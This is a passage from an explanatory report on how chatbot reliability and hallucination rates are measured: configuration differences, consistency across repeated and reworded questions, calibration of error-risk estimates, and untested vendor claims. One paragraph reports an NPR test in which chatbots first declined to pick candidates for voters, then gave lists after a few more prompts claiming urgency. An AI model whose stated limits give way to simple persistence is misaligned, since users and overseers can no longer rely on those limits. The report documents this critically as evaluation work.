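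Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because the web version of a chatbot can have extra instructions and search tools that the API lacks, and the temperature tests in an earlier section showed how much settings can matter. But Anthropic gave no estimate of the effect, and the nonprofit's comparison was internal. Publishing the graded answers from both versions to the same questions would settle the matter. Until then, the one-in-three rate is good evidence about the configuration the researchers tested and weaker evidence about what visitors to Claude's website saw. Microsoft did not object to the measurement, but its reply means that October's rate may no longer apply to Copilot.

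### Right once and right every time

NPR also ran a small test, which Bot Mutiny describes. Reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots which candidates to choose. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, in some of which the reporters said they were "in a hurry", every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters. OpenAI fairly objected that the experiment deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent ordinary use, but a test with one prompt per conversation would have recorded a refusal rate of 100%.

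Google researchers made a systematic test of consistency. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related variants. The researchers measured success in three ways:

| Measure | What a model must do | Five best models |
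|---|---|---|
| Single try | Answer a question correctly once | 96% to 98% |
| Ceiling | Succeed in a family at least once over repeated tries | 100% |
| Floor | Succeed consistently over repeated tries and all four variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The ceiling and the floor were much further apart for weaker models. One had a floor of 18.6% and a ceiling of at least 98.5%.

The best models get about 97% of individual answers right and pass 86% of families, a drop no larger than chance alone would produce. To pass a family, a model needs at least four right answers. If each answer has a 96% to 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, all four will be right 85% to 92% of the time.

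How reliability figures should inform an error-risk estimate depends on how the errors are spread. Suppose two models are each right 97% of the time. Model A has a 3% chance of error each time it answers any question. Model B always fails the same three questions out of 100 and always answers the rest correctly. If each model answers all 100 questions four times, Model A will be right all four times on about 89 questions, and Model B on 97.

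An estimator that assigns a 3% risk to every answer will look perfectly calibrated for both models if testers ask each question once. Model A does have a 3% chance of error on each question, but Model B is always right on most questions and always wrong on three. Agreement scores could catch Model A's occasional errors but not Model B's, because Model B gives the same wrong answers every time.

The ceiling of 100% shows that the five best models also gave right answers in the families they failed. Some of their failures may therefore resemble Model A's. But a model could fail one wording every time and answer the other three correctly, so repeating a question without rewording it could miss some errors.

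A risk estimate validated on single tries is also a poor guide to the risk of failure in tasks that need many answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, a model with 96% accuracy will fail more than half of tasks with 17 or more steps, and a model with 98% accuracy will fail more than half of those with 35 or more. An estimator that is perfectly calibrated for each step could still mislead a user who took its 3% risk for one step as the risk for the whole task.

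Testers can use the exam's design to validate an estimator for repeated use. They would write a family of variants for each question, ask each variant several times, and record the stated risk and the verdict each time. If the system is meant to withhold risky answers, the useful result is the share of families in which every released answer was right. The margin of error then depends on the number of families rather than the number of answers. For a model that passes 85.8% of 136 families, the 95% interval is about 79% to 91%, so many of the differences among the five best models could be due to chance.

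The exam's failure rates don't generalize to everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries and most people would find a failure absurd. Pictures accompany 316 of the 544 questions, and mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. A product that handles only text might do considerably better, particularly since extra reasoning helped much more with text than with pictures.

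### Why claims and results differ

The gaps in this section have five causes, and each needs a different kind of test:

| Cause | Examples | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different event | Real citations against true answers; recognising factual prompts against finding false claims; one right answer against several | Grade answers for the event that the claim names |
| Different questions | Legal questions designed to find weaknesses; simple questions that some model had already failed | Test a random sample of users' questions |
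| Different configuration | Claude through the API and on the web | Ask both versions the same questions |
| Missing labels | Error rates computed by a detector | Have people grade a random sample |
| Claim never tested | HaluGate's three steps together; Casetext's promise about CoCounsel | Publish a test of the complete product |

Casetext made the boldest claim that Magesh and colleagues collected. The company wrote in 2023 that its legal assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'", because it answers from reliable sources or not at all. The researchers did not test CoCounsel, so their rates for other products are not evidence for or against this claim. They found that Casetext and the other two companies had provided no clear evidence for their statements. If a company never defines "hallucination", its claim is also hard to refute, because it can answer any counterexample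 by saying it meant something else.

Without labels, a measured error rate can be unreliable. vLLM suggests using HaluGate to compare models by counting how many of their answers the detector flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 passages are hallucinations. With the recall and precision that vLLM reports for the second step, the detector would flag about 79 passages, and 26 of those flags would be wrong. If the third step then removed all the false alarms, the measured rate would fall to 5.3%, about half the true rate, even though the detector had become more precise.
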